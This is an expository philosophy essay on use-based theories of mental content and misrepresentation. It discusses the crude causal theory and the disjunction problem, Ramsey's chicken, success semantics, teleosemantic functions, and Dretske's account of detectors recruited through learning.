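# Use-based theories of mental content and the problem of misrepresentation

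## What a theory of mental content must explain, and what "use" can mean

Use-based theories of mental content are a family of views about how a state inside a creature can be about something outside it. A belief can be about a mountain in Tibet, and the firing of some cells in a rat's brain can be about the rat's location. What a state is about, or what it represents as being the case, is its content. On a use-based theory, content depends at least partly on what the rest of the system does with the state, did with it in the past, or should do with it. The main competitors are informational theories, on which content depends on what causes the state or correlates with it. Many philosophers combine the two.

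The problem in its modern form goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who took directedness toward an object to be the distinguishing feature of the mental. A simple first answer for words is that "cat" is about cats because it makes people think of cats. Shea (2018) explains in *Representation in Cognitive Science* why this answer does not work for thoughts. If a thought had its content only because a further thought interpreted it, that further thought would also need an interpreter, and the regress would never end. At least some mental states must therefore have content that does not derive from the content of anything else. Most philosophers working on the problem also want a naturalistic answer, one that explains content in terms of things like causes, correlations and evolutionary history, without relying on notions such as "about" or "means".

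### Signal, content and target

Suppose someone glimpses a crumpled sheet of paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses this mistake to distinguish a signal, its content and its target. The signal is the event in the person's brain that does the representing. Philosophers often write its name in capitals, here CAT. Its content makes it true of all cats and of nothing else. The target is the thing to which the person applies the signal on this occasion, which is the paper. The person misrepresents the paper because the target does not fit the content. The signal itself may be fine, since the same brain event in front of a real cat would have been a correct perception. The term "target" comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who used the distinction to argue that use-based theories leave no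 room for error, an argument discussed in the case of the chess program.

Many philosophers regard the capacity for error as a mark of representation, partly because of what content is. If the concept CAT is true only of cats, then someone who applies it to a dog has made a mistake. According to Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, if a theory does not settle the conditions under which a state is accurate, nobody can use the theory to show that the state has ever been inaccurate.

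The other reason is that psychologists use misrepresentation to explain why behaviour fails, just as they use correct representation to explain why it succeeds. In Shea's examples, a woman stumbles because she misperceived the ground, and a man who is fifteen minutes wrong about the time reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has left. The size of the man's error predicts how late he will be. Miłkowski argues in *Representationalism and Rationality* that a creature must also be able to misrepresent in order to learn from its mistakes. But it is puzzling how a signal's correctness can explain behaviour, because it depends on facts outside the creature that seem to make no difference to how one neuron acts on the next. The neurons would fire in the same way for the paper as for a cat that looked just like it.

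Smoke means fire in the sense philosophers call natural meaning, which resembles content but does not allow for falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this by comparing a girl's spots with a sentence. If Colleen's spots mean measles, then she has measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning when she is healthy, and is then false. Smoke is like the spots. If it comes from a machine on a theatre stage, an onlooker who infers a fire is wrong, but the smoke does not misrepresent anything.

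Fred Dretske, a leading developer of the informational approach, defined this relation exactly and called it indication. An event of type R indicates a condition C if and only if, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. The link need not be a law of nature. In a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells, a ringing bell indicates that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began pressing them, a ringing bell would no longer indicate this. By this definition, whenever R indicates C and R occurs, C must hold. Representation cannot require this, because a creature can represent a cat when there is no cat.

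One could relax the definition and require only that R make C more likely, so that P(C | R) is greater than P(C). R can then occur without C, but this still does not account for error, because R raises the probability of many conditions and the probabilities don't determine which one's absence would make R false. Choosing the condition most strongly correlated with R does not solve the problem. As Shea points out, a neural signal usually correlates best with other neural signals close to it in the causal chain. A disjunction is also more probable than either of its parts, since whatever is overhead is more likely to be an eagle or a crow than to be an eagle. And a creature may depend on a very weak correlation when the condition is the presence of a predator.

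### The crude causal theory

The simplest informational theory appeals to causes instead of probabilities. It holds that a signal means whatever causes it, so Rs represent Cs if and only if Cs cause Rs. Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory. According to Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, nobody has ever held it, but the way it fails shaped most later work. Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, shows the failure with a cat named Graycat, roughly as follows.

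1. A person has a signal, DOG, whose content we take to be *dog*.
2. One evening Graycat causes DOG to occur in that person.
3. Graycat is not a dog, so this ought to be an error.
4. On the crude causal theory, though, DOG represents whatever causes it, and Graycat has just caused it.
5. So the content of DOG was never *dog*. It is *dog or Graycat*, which is true of Graycat, and the person has made no mistake.

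A fox in poor light adds another item to the list, and so does a blow to the head that makes the person think of a dog. Anything that might have counted as an error becomes part of the content just because it occurs. Fodor named this the disjunction problem because the contents take the form "A or B or C".

Cummins raises two objections to amending the theory so that only reliable causes count, which would exclude Graycat as a fluke. First, if we describe the situation in enough detail (this light, this distance, this cat), the cat's effect on the person is reliable. Second, some errors are systematic. If someone always takes shrews for mice, shrews reliably cause their MOUSE signal, so the amended theory makes its content *mouse or shrew*.

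A better repair counts only the causes that operate in good conditions, with decent light and a clear view. This excludes the fox, but it still includes the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?", which makes people think of dogs even in good conditions and which nobody wants to include in the content of DOG. It also includes the pattern of light on the retina, which causes DOG every time the person sees a dog. Martínez objects that if scientists pick the good conditions to suit their own purposes, the result is a theory of what the signal represents for the scientists, when the aim was to find out what it represents for the creature that has it.

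Fodor's own solution was more ingenious. He argued that shrews cause MOUSE only because mice do, since shrews trigger it by looking like mice. If mice stopped causing MOUSE, shrews would stop too, but if shrews stopped, mice would still cause it. So the content is *mouse*. Cummins objects that if shrews stopped causing MOUSE because a mousy look no longer triggered it, mice would stop as well. To get the asymmetry Fodor needs, one has to imagine breaking the link from shrews in one way and the link from mice in another. Cummins admits that he has no conclusive argument against doing this, but he complains that such a contrivance no longer explains why MOUSE means *mouse*. His complaint seems fair, though it does not refute Fodor's solution.

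### Looking downstream

All of these repairs search among the causes of the signal, whereas use-based theorists look at its effects. They distinguish a signal's producer, the creature or part of a system that makes it, from its consumer, the creature or part that acts on it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the distinction with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have three alarm calls. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the first call, look up when they hear the second, and look down when they hear the third. These responses suit leopards, eagles and snakes respectively. Suppose the callers also give the second call for fast-moving clouds and low-flying aeroplanes. On the crude causal theory, the call would mean *eagle or cloud or aeroplane*. For Papineau it means *eagle*, because the hearers' response is appropriate to eagles, and the calls at clouds are mistakes.

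The same account can apply inside one animal, with the visual system as producer and the system that controls movement as consumer. It also avoids the regress of interpreters, because the consumer interprets the signal, in a sense, by acting in a certain way rather than by having another thought.

What counts as the use of a signal is less obvious than it sounds, and theorists have meant at least four things by it.

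The plainest sense of "use" is actual use, meaning what the system does with the signal. Few philosophers, if any, base content on this alone. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett come close, since they ascribe beliefs and desires to a whole agent based on how it behaves, but neither meant his view to cover neural signals. Egan also gives present use a large role. On her view, scientists may assign content to a neural structure only if they can explain how the system uses it in exercising some capacity, such as vision, and their explanatory interests settle whatever the facts leave open. The problem with relying on actual use alone is that it includes misuse. A pedestrian who steps around a piece of paper to avoid startling what he takes to be a cat has actually used CAT in response to paper.

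Other philosophers appeal to dispositions, meaning what the system would do with the signal, even if the occasion never comes. In Ned Block's version, which concerns inference, the concept of a dog gets its content from the perceptions and beliefs that would lead a person to apply it and from the conclusions the person would then draw, such as that this thing might bite. If every such inference counts, a change anywhere in a person's beliefs changes the content of all of them. Christopher Peacocke and others have tried to find a privileged set of inferences for each concept, but Shea reports that it has been difficult to find sets that most users of a concept share and that still distinguish one concept from another. Error is a problem here too, because a person is also disposed to take blown paper for a cat in bad light, and something else has to make that disposition a bad one.

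For Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Dretske in his later work, the uses that matter are the past ones that explain why the system still has signals of this type. Millikan and Papineau start from natural selection but also allow for learning. Dretske concentrates on learning within one animal's life, in which a detector gains control of a movement because of what the detector indicates. He calls this process recruitment.

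The last sense of use is successful use, which is the oldest of these proposals. Richard Braithwaite suggested in 1933 that to believe something is to be ready to act in a way that would suit one's needs if it were true. J. T. Whyte and Papineau developed this into the view that the content of a belief is, roughly, the condition under which the actions it prompts would satisfy the agent's desires. Shea gives an example. His computer makes a sound, which puts him in an internal state that causes him to click on his inbox. He wants to read his messages, and the click succeeds if there is a new email, so the content of the state is *there is a new email*. If the sound came from someone else's machine, the click fails and the state is false.

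These last two ideas work best together, because success needs a standard. If the standard is what the agent desires, the content of those desires must be explained too. Millikan and Papineau take the standard from biology. In Papineau's general formula, a consumer responds to a signal R with some behaviour B, and the consumer has the biological purpose of bringing about some end E. R then represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E. Theories of this kind are called teleosemantic, and they depend on the claim that a part of an animal can have a purpose that nobody intended.

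### Functions and the failure to perform them

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. The noise is useful to doctors, but the heart's function is to pump. According to the selected-effect account of function, this is because natural selection favoured hearts for their pumping. Animals have hearts today partly because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the noise was a by-product. Larry Wright gave an early version of this account in the 1970s. He proposed that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This definition is too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, but nobody would call that its function. Later writers therefore required that X be there because of selection for doing Z, or a similar process.

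Roughly, Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) describes two ways an item can get a function. It may be a copy of earlier items that did a certain thing, and exist because they did it. Or it may be the product of a device that has the function of doing that thing and does it by making such items, which gives the item a derived function. The second way matters for signals that are new to an individual animal and so aren't copies of earlier ones. Functions can also lapse. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but flying is no longer the function of penguins' flippers, so some philosophers count only recent selection when they assign functions.

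Because an item's function depends on its history, the item keeps that function even when it can't perform it. Millikan's examples are a diseased heart that cannot pump and a can opener that will not open a can. Pumping and opening cans are still their functions, which is why we call them diseased and defective. An item can also fail to perform its function without being defective. Papineau notes that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, although that is their function. This second kind of failure is probably the better model for the paper and the cat, where the person's visual system may have been working perfectly in unfavourable conditions. The "should" here is modest, since a biologist who calls a heart diseased is comparing it with what selection favoured hearts for, without implying that anyone has a duty to do anything.

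Millikan accepts a strange consequence of the account. Suppose that scattered molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living person. The double would have no functions, because it would have no history, and the thing in its chest would not be for pumping blood. She compares it to fool's gold, which only looks like gold. On a theory that derives content from functions, the double's brain states would not be about anything either, which many people find very hard to believe. Shea takes a middle position. He argues that at its first moment the double has no record of successful behaviour for content to explain, so its lack of content matters little. But the double would soon begin to learn and to keep itself alive, and he sees no good reason why content should still require evolution after that.

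In 1975, Cummins defended a rival account on which a part's function is whatever it currently contributes to some capacity of the larger system. On this view, clouds arguably have the function of making rain within the water cycle, though they have no purpose. The account suits a scientist who wants to know how a system works now, regardless of its history. Its drawback for a theory of content is that a part has a function only if it can perform it, so a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping. Some defenders reply that biology can do without the notion of malfunction, and others reply that abnormal functioning is just statistically unusual functioning.

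We can test a use-based account of a particular signal by asking which content it assigns to the signal and which uses of the signal it counts as errors. The crude causal theory assigns every signal a content, but that content is true of everything that ever sets the signal off, so no use counts as an error. An account can also fail by leaving open which of two contents a signal has. If CAT might mean either *cat* or *small moving animal*, then applying it to blown paper is an error on both readings, but applying it to a passing rabbit is an error only if it means *cat*. Until something decides between the readings, there is no fact about whether a person who sees a rabbit as a cat has made a mistake.

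## The chicken and the caterpillar: content as the condition for successful action

A chicken eats some caterpillars of a certain kind, has unpleasant experiences as a result, and avoids that kind from then on. In 1927, six years before Braithwaite's proposal, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey used this example to sketch a theory on which the content of a belief depends on when acting on it is useful. The sketch takes up only a few lines of his contribution to a symposium, Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927). Ramsey wrote that we can say the chicken believes the caterpillars to be poisonous and mean only that it avoids eating them because of its unpleasant experiences. This behaviour is related to poison because it is useful if and only if the caterpillars really are poisonous. More generally, he proposed that if p is the necessary and sufficient condition for some actions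 to be useful, we might call those actions a belief that p, and the belief is true if p.

Ramsey introduced the chicken example after arguing that there is no separate problem of truth. To say that it is true that Caesar was murdered is just to say that Caesar was murdered. We still need to explain why a judgement is the judgement that Caesar was murdered rather than another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, his reading of Charles Peirce and Bertrand Russell first inspired the paper, in which his philosophy of mind began to show a pragmatist tendency.

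Suppose the caterpillars were harmless and something else the chicken ate that morning made it ill. The chicken would still avoid the caterpillars, but its belief would be false, because it would be missing out on safe food. The illness explains why the chicken has the belief, but it does not determine what the belief is about. On the crude causal theory, the harmless caterpillars would become part of the belief's content, because they now trigger the avoidance.

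Ramsey's condition is not quite right, because avoiding the caterpillars would also be useful if they carried a parasite instead of poison. The condition that makes avoidance useful is therefore closer to *bad to eat* than to *poisonous*. Ramsey thought that an exact analysis would be very difficult, and he moved on to his real subject, beliefs expressed in words. He held that the importance of these beliefs, too, lies in their causes and especially their effects, but he noted that believing p does not always lead to the same action.

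### Success semantics

What someone does because of a belief depends on what they want. A chicken that believes the caterpillars to be poisonous leaves them alone, while a murderer with the same belief puts them in someone's soup. Later philosophers therefore added desires to Ramsey's condition and called the result success semantics. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes the formula that J. T. Whyte gave in 1990, which amounts to this:

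*A belief has the content p if and only if p is the condition that guarantees that the action which the belief and any given desire would together cause will satisfy that desire.*

The chicken is hard to fit into this formula. If it only wants to avoid illness, then leaving the caterpillars alone will satisfy that desire whether or not they are poisonous, so we get no condition. We have to credit the chicken with something like a desire to eat whatever it safely can. Leaving the caterpillars alone then satisfies the desire only if they are poisonous. Ramsey's word "useful" avoided this difficulty because it covered the lost meal as well as the illness.

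The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a simpler example from Papineau. A man's desire for food combines with one of his beliefs to send him to the fridge. The trip will get him food only if there is food in the fridge, so the content of the belief is *there is food in the fridge*. The belief has this content whether he got it from remembering yesterday's shopping or from a housemate's lie. If someone has emptied the fridge, the belief is false and the trip gets him no food.

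This also helps with the puzzle of how a belief's correctness, which depends on facts outside the head, can explain anything. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, compares two explanations. In the first, a man goes to the fridge because he wants food and believes that going there will get him some. This explains his movements even if the belief is false. In the second, he gets food because he wants it, he believes that going to the fridge will get him some, and his belief is true. The second explanation includes truth because it accounts for a result in the world. One could avoid mentioning truth by explaining the trip first and then explaining the meal by the food in the fridge. Papineau allows that this may be possible, but he thinks it would hide the general pattern that true beliefs help people get what they want.

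### Luck, other beliefs and locked doors

False beliefs often lead to success and true ones to failure. We would expect the opposite if a false belief is one whose success condition does not hold.

Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, believing that there is water in it. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool halfway there and drinks, so its action succeeds even though its belief is false. Success semantics can allow for this, because the truth condition has to guarantee success for beliefs of this type in general, not just on one lucky trip. But *there is water in the stream or on the way to it* would guarantee a drink on every trip of this kind, and that condition did hold. Whyte's formula helps to exclude this longer content because it covers "any desire". A monkey that wanted to bathe in the stream would act on the same belief, and a small pool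 along the way would be no use to it. But if an animal only ever used the state to find a drink, the formula would not rule out the longer content.

Papineau's own answer is that the belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and it did not do that. He compares the belief to an insect's camouflage that happens to delight a child, whose laughter scares away a bird. The camouflage saved the insect, but not by hiding it. The comparison is good, but it assumes we already know that the belief's function concerns the stream.

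Most actions depend on several beliefs at once. In Nanay's example, a person who wants cookies believes that they are in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen. If the cupboard is in the hall, the trip to the kitchen fails, even though the belief about the cookies is true. Defining a belief's content as the condition that guarantees success if the person's other beliefs are true would be circular, because the definition would rely on the notion of truth it is meant to explain.

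The usual reply is to work out the contents of all the beliefs together. The belief about the cookies also helps cause other actions, such as telling a child where to look or hiding the cupboard key, and each action involves different further beliefs. Each action gives us something like an equation, in which the action is guaranteed to succeed if all the beliefs behind it are true. Papineau proposes that the beliefs have whatever contents solve all the equations at once. This means we don't need to know the content of any belief beforehand, but it does not show that there is only one solution.

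Obstacles have proved harder to deal with. Suppose that the cookies are in the cupboard and the cupboard is in the kitchen, but the door is locked, and the person has never thought about whether it is. All the relevant beliefs are true, but the action still fails. If the content of the belief about the cookies has to guarantee success, we must add *and the door is unlocked* to it, and then a great deal more. The belief would then be false whenever anything went wrong, which is the opposite of the problem with the crude causal theory, which left no room for error.

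Whyte replied that people also act on a belief that nothing physical stands in their way, which he called a no-impediment belief. When the door is locked, the no-impediment belief is false, but the belief about the cookies can still be true.

Nanay argues that this reply fails however we define no-impediment beliefs. If they are the beliefs people need in order to act at all, their truth does not guarantee success. A person who sets off for the cupboard only has to lack the belief that something is in the way, which is different from believing that nothing is. People also attempt things that they think may well fail, so at most they need to believe that they have a chance, and that belief can be true even when the action fails. If we instead define a no-impediment belief as whatever belief would guarantee success if it and the person's other beliefs were true, then true beliefs guarantee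 success only by definition, and we learn nothing about content. Nanay's argument seems decisive against the reply as Whyte gave it. It is also hard to believe that a chicken has a standing belief about impediments.

Success semantics has a related difficulty with beliefs that people hold with less than full confidence. In *Success Semantics and Partial Belief*, Ida is only 50 per cent confident that p, and she accepts a bet that pays $500 if p is false and costs her nothing otherwise. Her action will get her what she wants if p is false, so the formula seems to give her belief the wrong content. Defenders of success semantics answer that we should look at what Ida would do if she were fully confident that p, but the paper disputes this answer.

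### What desires are for

Success semantics explains the content of beliefs by what would satisfy desires, so it also needs an account of what satisfies a desire. The obvious account, which mirrors the one for beliefs, is that a desire is for whatever the actions based on it would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. But then each account relies on the other. Papineau compares this to solving a single equation with two unknowns. Suppose we reinterpret the cookie-lover by exchanging cookies and crackers throughout, so that she wants crackers and believes there are crackers in the cupboard. She walks to the cupboard exactly as before, and she will still get what she wants if her belief is true. Both interpretations fit the two accounts, so the accounts do not determine which interpretation is right.

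Whyte tried to escape the circle by starting with basic desires, whose content he could explain without mentioning beliefs. A basic desire is for whatever makes it go away and also makes the person more likely to repeat the behaviour that led there. Eating cherries has both effects on a desire to eat cherries. A hard blow to the stomach might also end the desire, but it would not make anyone more likely to repeat what led to it. Whyte saw that good imitation cherries would have the same effects as real ones, even on someone who wanted only real ones, so he added that the effects must persist however much the person's senses improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we cannot say what counts as an improvement without already assuming what the person wants.

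Papineau has simpler counterexamples to the idea that satisfaction makes a desire go away. Eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and people who cannot get something sometimes stop wanting it, like the fox with the sour grapes. Whyte's requirement about repeated behaviour handles the sour grapes case but not the peanut case. Chandler adds that Whyte never explains the content of non-basic desires. Whyte hoped to use basic desires to explain the content of beliefs, and then use beliefs to explain the content of the remaining desires. But on his own formula, a belief's content depends on every desire it could combine with, including those whose content has not yet been explained.

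Papineau tries to avoid this problem by appealing to selection. A desire is for the effect it was selected to produce, and this selection can happen over generations or through learning in one animal's life. If natural selection favoured the desire for food because it led our ancestors to get food, then getting food satisfies it. Papineau then explains the content of beliefs in terms of desires. Beliefs have the function of guiding actions so that they satisfy desires, and a belief's content is the condition under which the actions it guides will succeed in satisfying them.

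Natural selection ultimately favours survival and reproduction, but on this account not every desire is for them. Papineau argues that evolution gave us nearer goals, such as warmth and sex, because working out which action would leave the most descendants would probably overtax our brains. He adds that a desire for water has done its own job once water is in the body, even if a faulty stomach means that the water does no good. A belief can therefore be true even when acting on it brings no biological benefit. If a person wants chocolate and believes that the corner shop sells it, her belief is true as long as the shop does sell it, however bad the chocolate may be for her.

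The same distinction helps with beliefs that evolution may have given us because they are false. Perhaps people facing an unavoidable fight tend to believe that they won't be hurt, because those who believed it did not flinch. If the belief's function is to stop them flinching, it can perform that function even when they are about to be hurt. Papineau answers that the belief has two functions, and that only the usual one, helping to satisfy desires, determines its content. In his example, Cuthbert Coward wants above all to stay unscathed. He is persuaded that he will not be hurt, so he joins the battle and is wounded. He does not flinch, but he does not get what he wants, because his belief is false.

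It is less clear what Papineau can say about desires without the right history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a desire to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns and two half cabbages for breasts. Probably nobody has ever wanted this. If someone did for the first time, selection would never have favoured the desire for anything, so on his account it would have no content. A desire for rain tomorrow cannot bring about rain, so it cannot have been selected for doing so. A desire to smoke does lead to smoking, but it is hard to see how selection could have favoured it for that.

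Papineau can reply that some desires and beliefs get their content directly from selection, and that the concepts in them get content from their role in those desires and beliefs. People can then recombine these concepts into thoughts nobody has had before. This reply is plausible, but the encyclopedia's entry raises the worry that it is ad hoc, because it is unclear why a desire to blow up a plane with a shoe bomb should get its content from the concepts in it when the belief that there is food in the fridge does not.

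In his later work, Papineau uses Millikan's idea that a device can pass on a function to the new things it makes. If a chameleon's skin turns a shade of brown that no chameleon has had before, the shade still has the function of matching the branch, because selection favoured the mechanism for matching whatever is behind the animal. In the same way, the thought that old tables make good toothpicks can have a function the first time anyone thinks it. This accounts for new combinations of concepts, but the content of the concepts themselves still needs explaining. No gene was selected for producing the concept of a toothpick, and Papineau suggests only that learning might have given the concept a function.

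### States that guide a single action

Nanay proposes to apply Ramsey's idea only to the states that immediately precede and guide an action, which he calls pragmatic representations. He gives up the attempt to cover all beliefs and points out that Ramsey never claimed that much. To pick up an apple, for example, a person has to represent its location to reach in the right direction, its size to open the hand far enough, and its weight to lift with the right force.

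Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs, using a demonstration he saw at a science museum. Visitors put on goggles that shift their view to the left, then try to throw a basketball into a basket. At first they throw too far to the left, but after several attempts they get it in. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. Nanay says that throughout the relearning they see the basket in front of them and believe it is there, so something that guides the throw changes while their beliefs stay the same.

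Nanay also weakens the link between correctness and success. A correct pragmatic representation makes the action more likely to succeed but does not guarantee it, since the apple might explode when touched. In symbols, if C is the condition under which the representation is correct, P(success | C) > P(success | not C), and this must hold whatever else is going on in the person's mind. A true belief about cookies fails this requirement because it helps only if the person's other beliefs do not mislead her. To keep the content from becoming too broad, Nanay ties it to the largest action whose success the representation makes more likely in this way. If the representation guides grasping an apple, that action is the whole grasp, not just the reach.

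The resulting contents are modest. Suppose Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant. Slapping Leach takes exactly the same movement as slapping Grant, so Nanay holds that the same representation guides both. It represents where the man's face is, how it is turned and how far away it is, but not who he is.

González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that unforeseen obstacles still defeat this version, which seems plausible. A grasp is more likely to succeed if nobody has glued the apple to the table, whatever the person has in mind. By Nanay's test, the absence of glue seems to belong to the content of the representation. Nanay could reply that only properties needed to guide the movement count, such as size and position, but then something other than success would help determine the content.

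Nanay thinks his theory returns to Ramsey's chicken, since animals that chase prey and run from predators must have pragmatic representations too. But the theory probably does not give the chicken the belief Ramsey described. To steer around a caterpillar, the chicken needs to represent where the caterpillar is and perhaps which way it is crawling. The movement would be the same if the caterpillar were harmless, so by the reasoning Nanay applies to Cary Grant, the state guiding the movement does not represent the caterpillar as poisonous.

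## The trained animal: how a detector is recruited to control behaviour

Ramsey mentioned the chicken's unpleasant experiences but gave them no part in determining what its belief was about. In Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988), such experiences help give a belief its content. Dretske took from Ramsey the idea that a belief is a map by which an animal steers, and tried to explain how learning could turn a brain state into such a map. Roughly, training connects a detector to a movement because the detector indicates a certain condition, and the detector thereby acquires the function of indicating that condition. The detector can now be wrong, because it can fail to perform this function.

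Dretske also wanted to show that beliefs explain what we do. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, introduce the problem with the example of a man who walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. His legs move because nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and biologists may one day explain the whole movement without mentioning his beliefs. Dretske thought the man's belief would still explain something.

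### The rat and the light

A rat lives in a box with a light and a lever. Pressing the lever (movement M) brings food when the light is on (condition F) and nothing when it is off. Even before training, the rat has a state C in its visual system that occurs when the light is on. C indicates the light, as many other states in the rat's brain probably do, but none of them yet makes the rat press the lever.

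Eventually the rat presses the lever by chance while the light is on, and it gets some food. After enough repetitions, C starts to cause pressing. C gains this control because it indicates the light. If the rat also has a state that occurs when the floor is warm, and warmth has nothing to do with food, training will not connect that state to the lever. Dretske concludes that C has acquired the function of indicating that the light is on, and therefore represents the light as being on. Because C also guides what the rat does, he counts it as a simple belief.

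The rat must also want the food. Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that Dretske identified a basic desire for food with the animal's tendency to form connections like this one when a movement brings food. The content of that desire then does not depend on the contents of the rat's beliefs, which is what Whyte wanted from his basic desires.

Researchers have found something similar in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches a fleshy spout called the siphon. Sensory neurons in the siphon connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill, and each responds to touch in its own region of the siphon. Lockery and Stich describe experiments from 1983 in which researchers paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail. Afterwards the gill responded more strongly to that neuron, but not to a second one that they had not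 paired with the shock. Later work traced the change to the synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

The slug was trained by classical conditioning, in which the shock comes regardless of what the animal does, while the rat was trained by operant conditioning, in which the food depends on pressing the lever. Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske's account fits both, since in each case the detector that gains control is the one that indicates the relevant condition. It also doesn't matter to the account that the slug's training strengthened an existing connection instead of creating a new one.

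### Accidents, engineers and natural selection

A detector, or indicator, is an internal state whose occurrence depends on some condition and so carries information about it. Harnessing a detector means connecting its output to a mechanism that controls behaviour. A detector is recruited when learning or selection harnesses it because of what it indicates.

Philosophers often use these words more loosely. Dretske writes of C being "recruited as a cause of M" and adds that this happened because of what C indicates, as if recruitment could also happen for another reason. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, uses "harnessed" for neurons that help turn an owl's head towards sounds, and "recruited" for a state that makes his cat run to her dish. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, mostly describes the same process as a state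 gaining control of a movement. "Receptor" is another common word for a detector, and *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* treats the two as equivalent.

The difference between harnessing and recruitment matters when the connection between C and pressing is an accident. Imagine a second rat whose brain developed abnormally, so that C has caused pressing since birth. Like the trained rat, it presses the lever when the light comes on. But the fact that C indicates the light does not explain why C causes pressing, so on Dretske's account C does not have the function of indicating the light. If C occurs in the dark, the rat presses the lever but does not misrepresent anything. This could change if pressing brings food and the food maintains the connection. On Rupert's reading of Dretske, a detector can become a representation when reward maintains its innate control over behaviour.

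An engineer connects a thermostat to a furnace because the thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature. The strip therefore has the function of indicating the temperature. But it has this function because of what the engineer believed and wanted, and a theory of content still has to explain those beliefs and desires. The rat's training avoids this problem because the food can have its effect without anyone knowing what C indicates, or even that C exists.

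Natural selection can also recruit a detector without a designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of rabbits with a mutation that gives them neurons that fire when dogs are near and make the rabbits freeze. Dogs are less likely to notice these rabbits, so the mutation spreads. Millikan and Papineau would accept that this history can give the neurons content. Dretske thought that what a detector indicates could plausibly explain an animal's behaviour only if the animal had learned the behaviour by using the detector. Suppose a newborn rabbit's neurons have never responded to a dog. Its genes explain why these neurons make it freeze, and the neurons' usefulness to its ancestors explains only why those genes are now common. Dretske had also required learning in a 1986 paper, for reasons that come up in the case of the magnetic bacterium.

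It is debatable whether recruitment is enough for representation. *Representation Re-construed* reports an objection from the philosopher William Ramsey that a mechanism can include a part because the part carries information, even though carrying information is not the part's function. A firing pin's function is to set off the cartridge when someone pulls the trigger, and nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger's position. Similarly, C's function may be just to make the rat press at the right moments.

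*Representation Re-construed* answers that scientists attribute representations only to systems they see as organisms, with goals and behaviour. Rupert instead requires that the state help explain intelligent behaviour, and that it come to do so through distinctively cognitive processes such as learning. Both answers exclude the gun, but neither seems to identify anything C does in the rat that the firing pin does not do in the gun.

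### Triggering and structuring causes

On a hot day, a friend's garage door suddenly opens. The heat bent a strip in a thermostat connected to the door's motor, which closed a circuit and started the motor. This explains what triggered the door, but we may also want to know why anyone connected a thermostat to it. Lockery and Stich suggest that the friend may have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke.

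Dretske calls the heat the triggering cause of the door's opening, and whatever led to the wiring its structuring cause. A triggering cause sets off a process, and a structuring cause explains why that trigger has that effect. He later gave a simpler example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004). Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

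Dretske applied this distinction to behaviour, which he took to be a process in which an internal state causes a movement. If someone lifts the rat's paw onto the lever, the movement is not part of the rat's behaviour. When the rat presses the lever itself, the light triggers the process, and neuroscientists could in principle trace it from the retina to the paw. The rat's training explains why C causes pressing and not some other movement. As Lockery and Stich point out, a complete description of the circuit would not tell us why one rat presses the lever when its identical twin does not. To explain that difference, we need to know each rat's history.

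This is how Dretske hoped to give content a role in explaining behaviour. In an example Rupert uses, an opera singer's voice may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words has nothing to do with it. Dretske admits that C is like the voice in this respect, since C's physical properties make the paw move. But he thought content could help explain why C is connected to the paw.

Ludwig objects that we don't need to know about people's learning histories to explain their actions by their reasons. If we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still say that he opened the window because he wanted fresh air. This objection won't persuade anyone who agrees with Millikan about the accidental double, but Ludwig has two others that don't depend on such cases.

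One problem is that a belief can lead to almost any behaviour, depending on what else the person believes and wants. Someone who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing. If the belief got its content by coming to cause one movement, that content does not explain why the belief later causes a different one. Dretske could say that learning gives a state a more flexible role, in which its effects depend on the person's other states. But Ludwig doubts that simple reward can explain how a state gets such a role. Rewards affect the brain in the same way whatever distant condition the state indicates, so it is hard to see how they could fit the state's role to its content.

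Ludwig also objects that C acquires its content too late to explain why it causes M. C has that content only once it has come to cause M because it indicated F. The fact that C indicated the light during training explains the connection instead. If Dretske replied that C represents whatever it indicated in the past, then almost everything would represent something, because almost everything has indicated something.

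Dretske replied that citing content can still identify the real cause. When we call a red patch of skin sunburn, we identify the sun as its cause, although being sunburn is not what made the skin red. The analogy makes the reply intelligible, but the reply concedes that content itself is not the cause. Ludwig asks why we should mention content when we could just mention what C used to indicate.

Other critics deny that even indication explains the connection. It formed because, on a series of particular occasions, C occurred, the light was on and pressing brought food. If C and the light had coincided on those occasions by luck, C would not have indicated the light, but the same connection would have formed.

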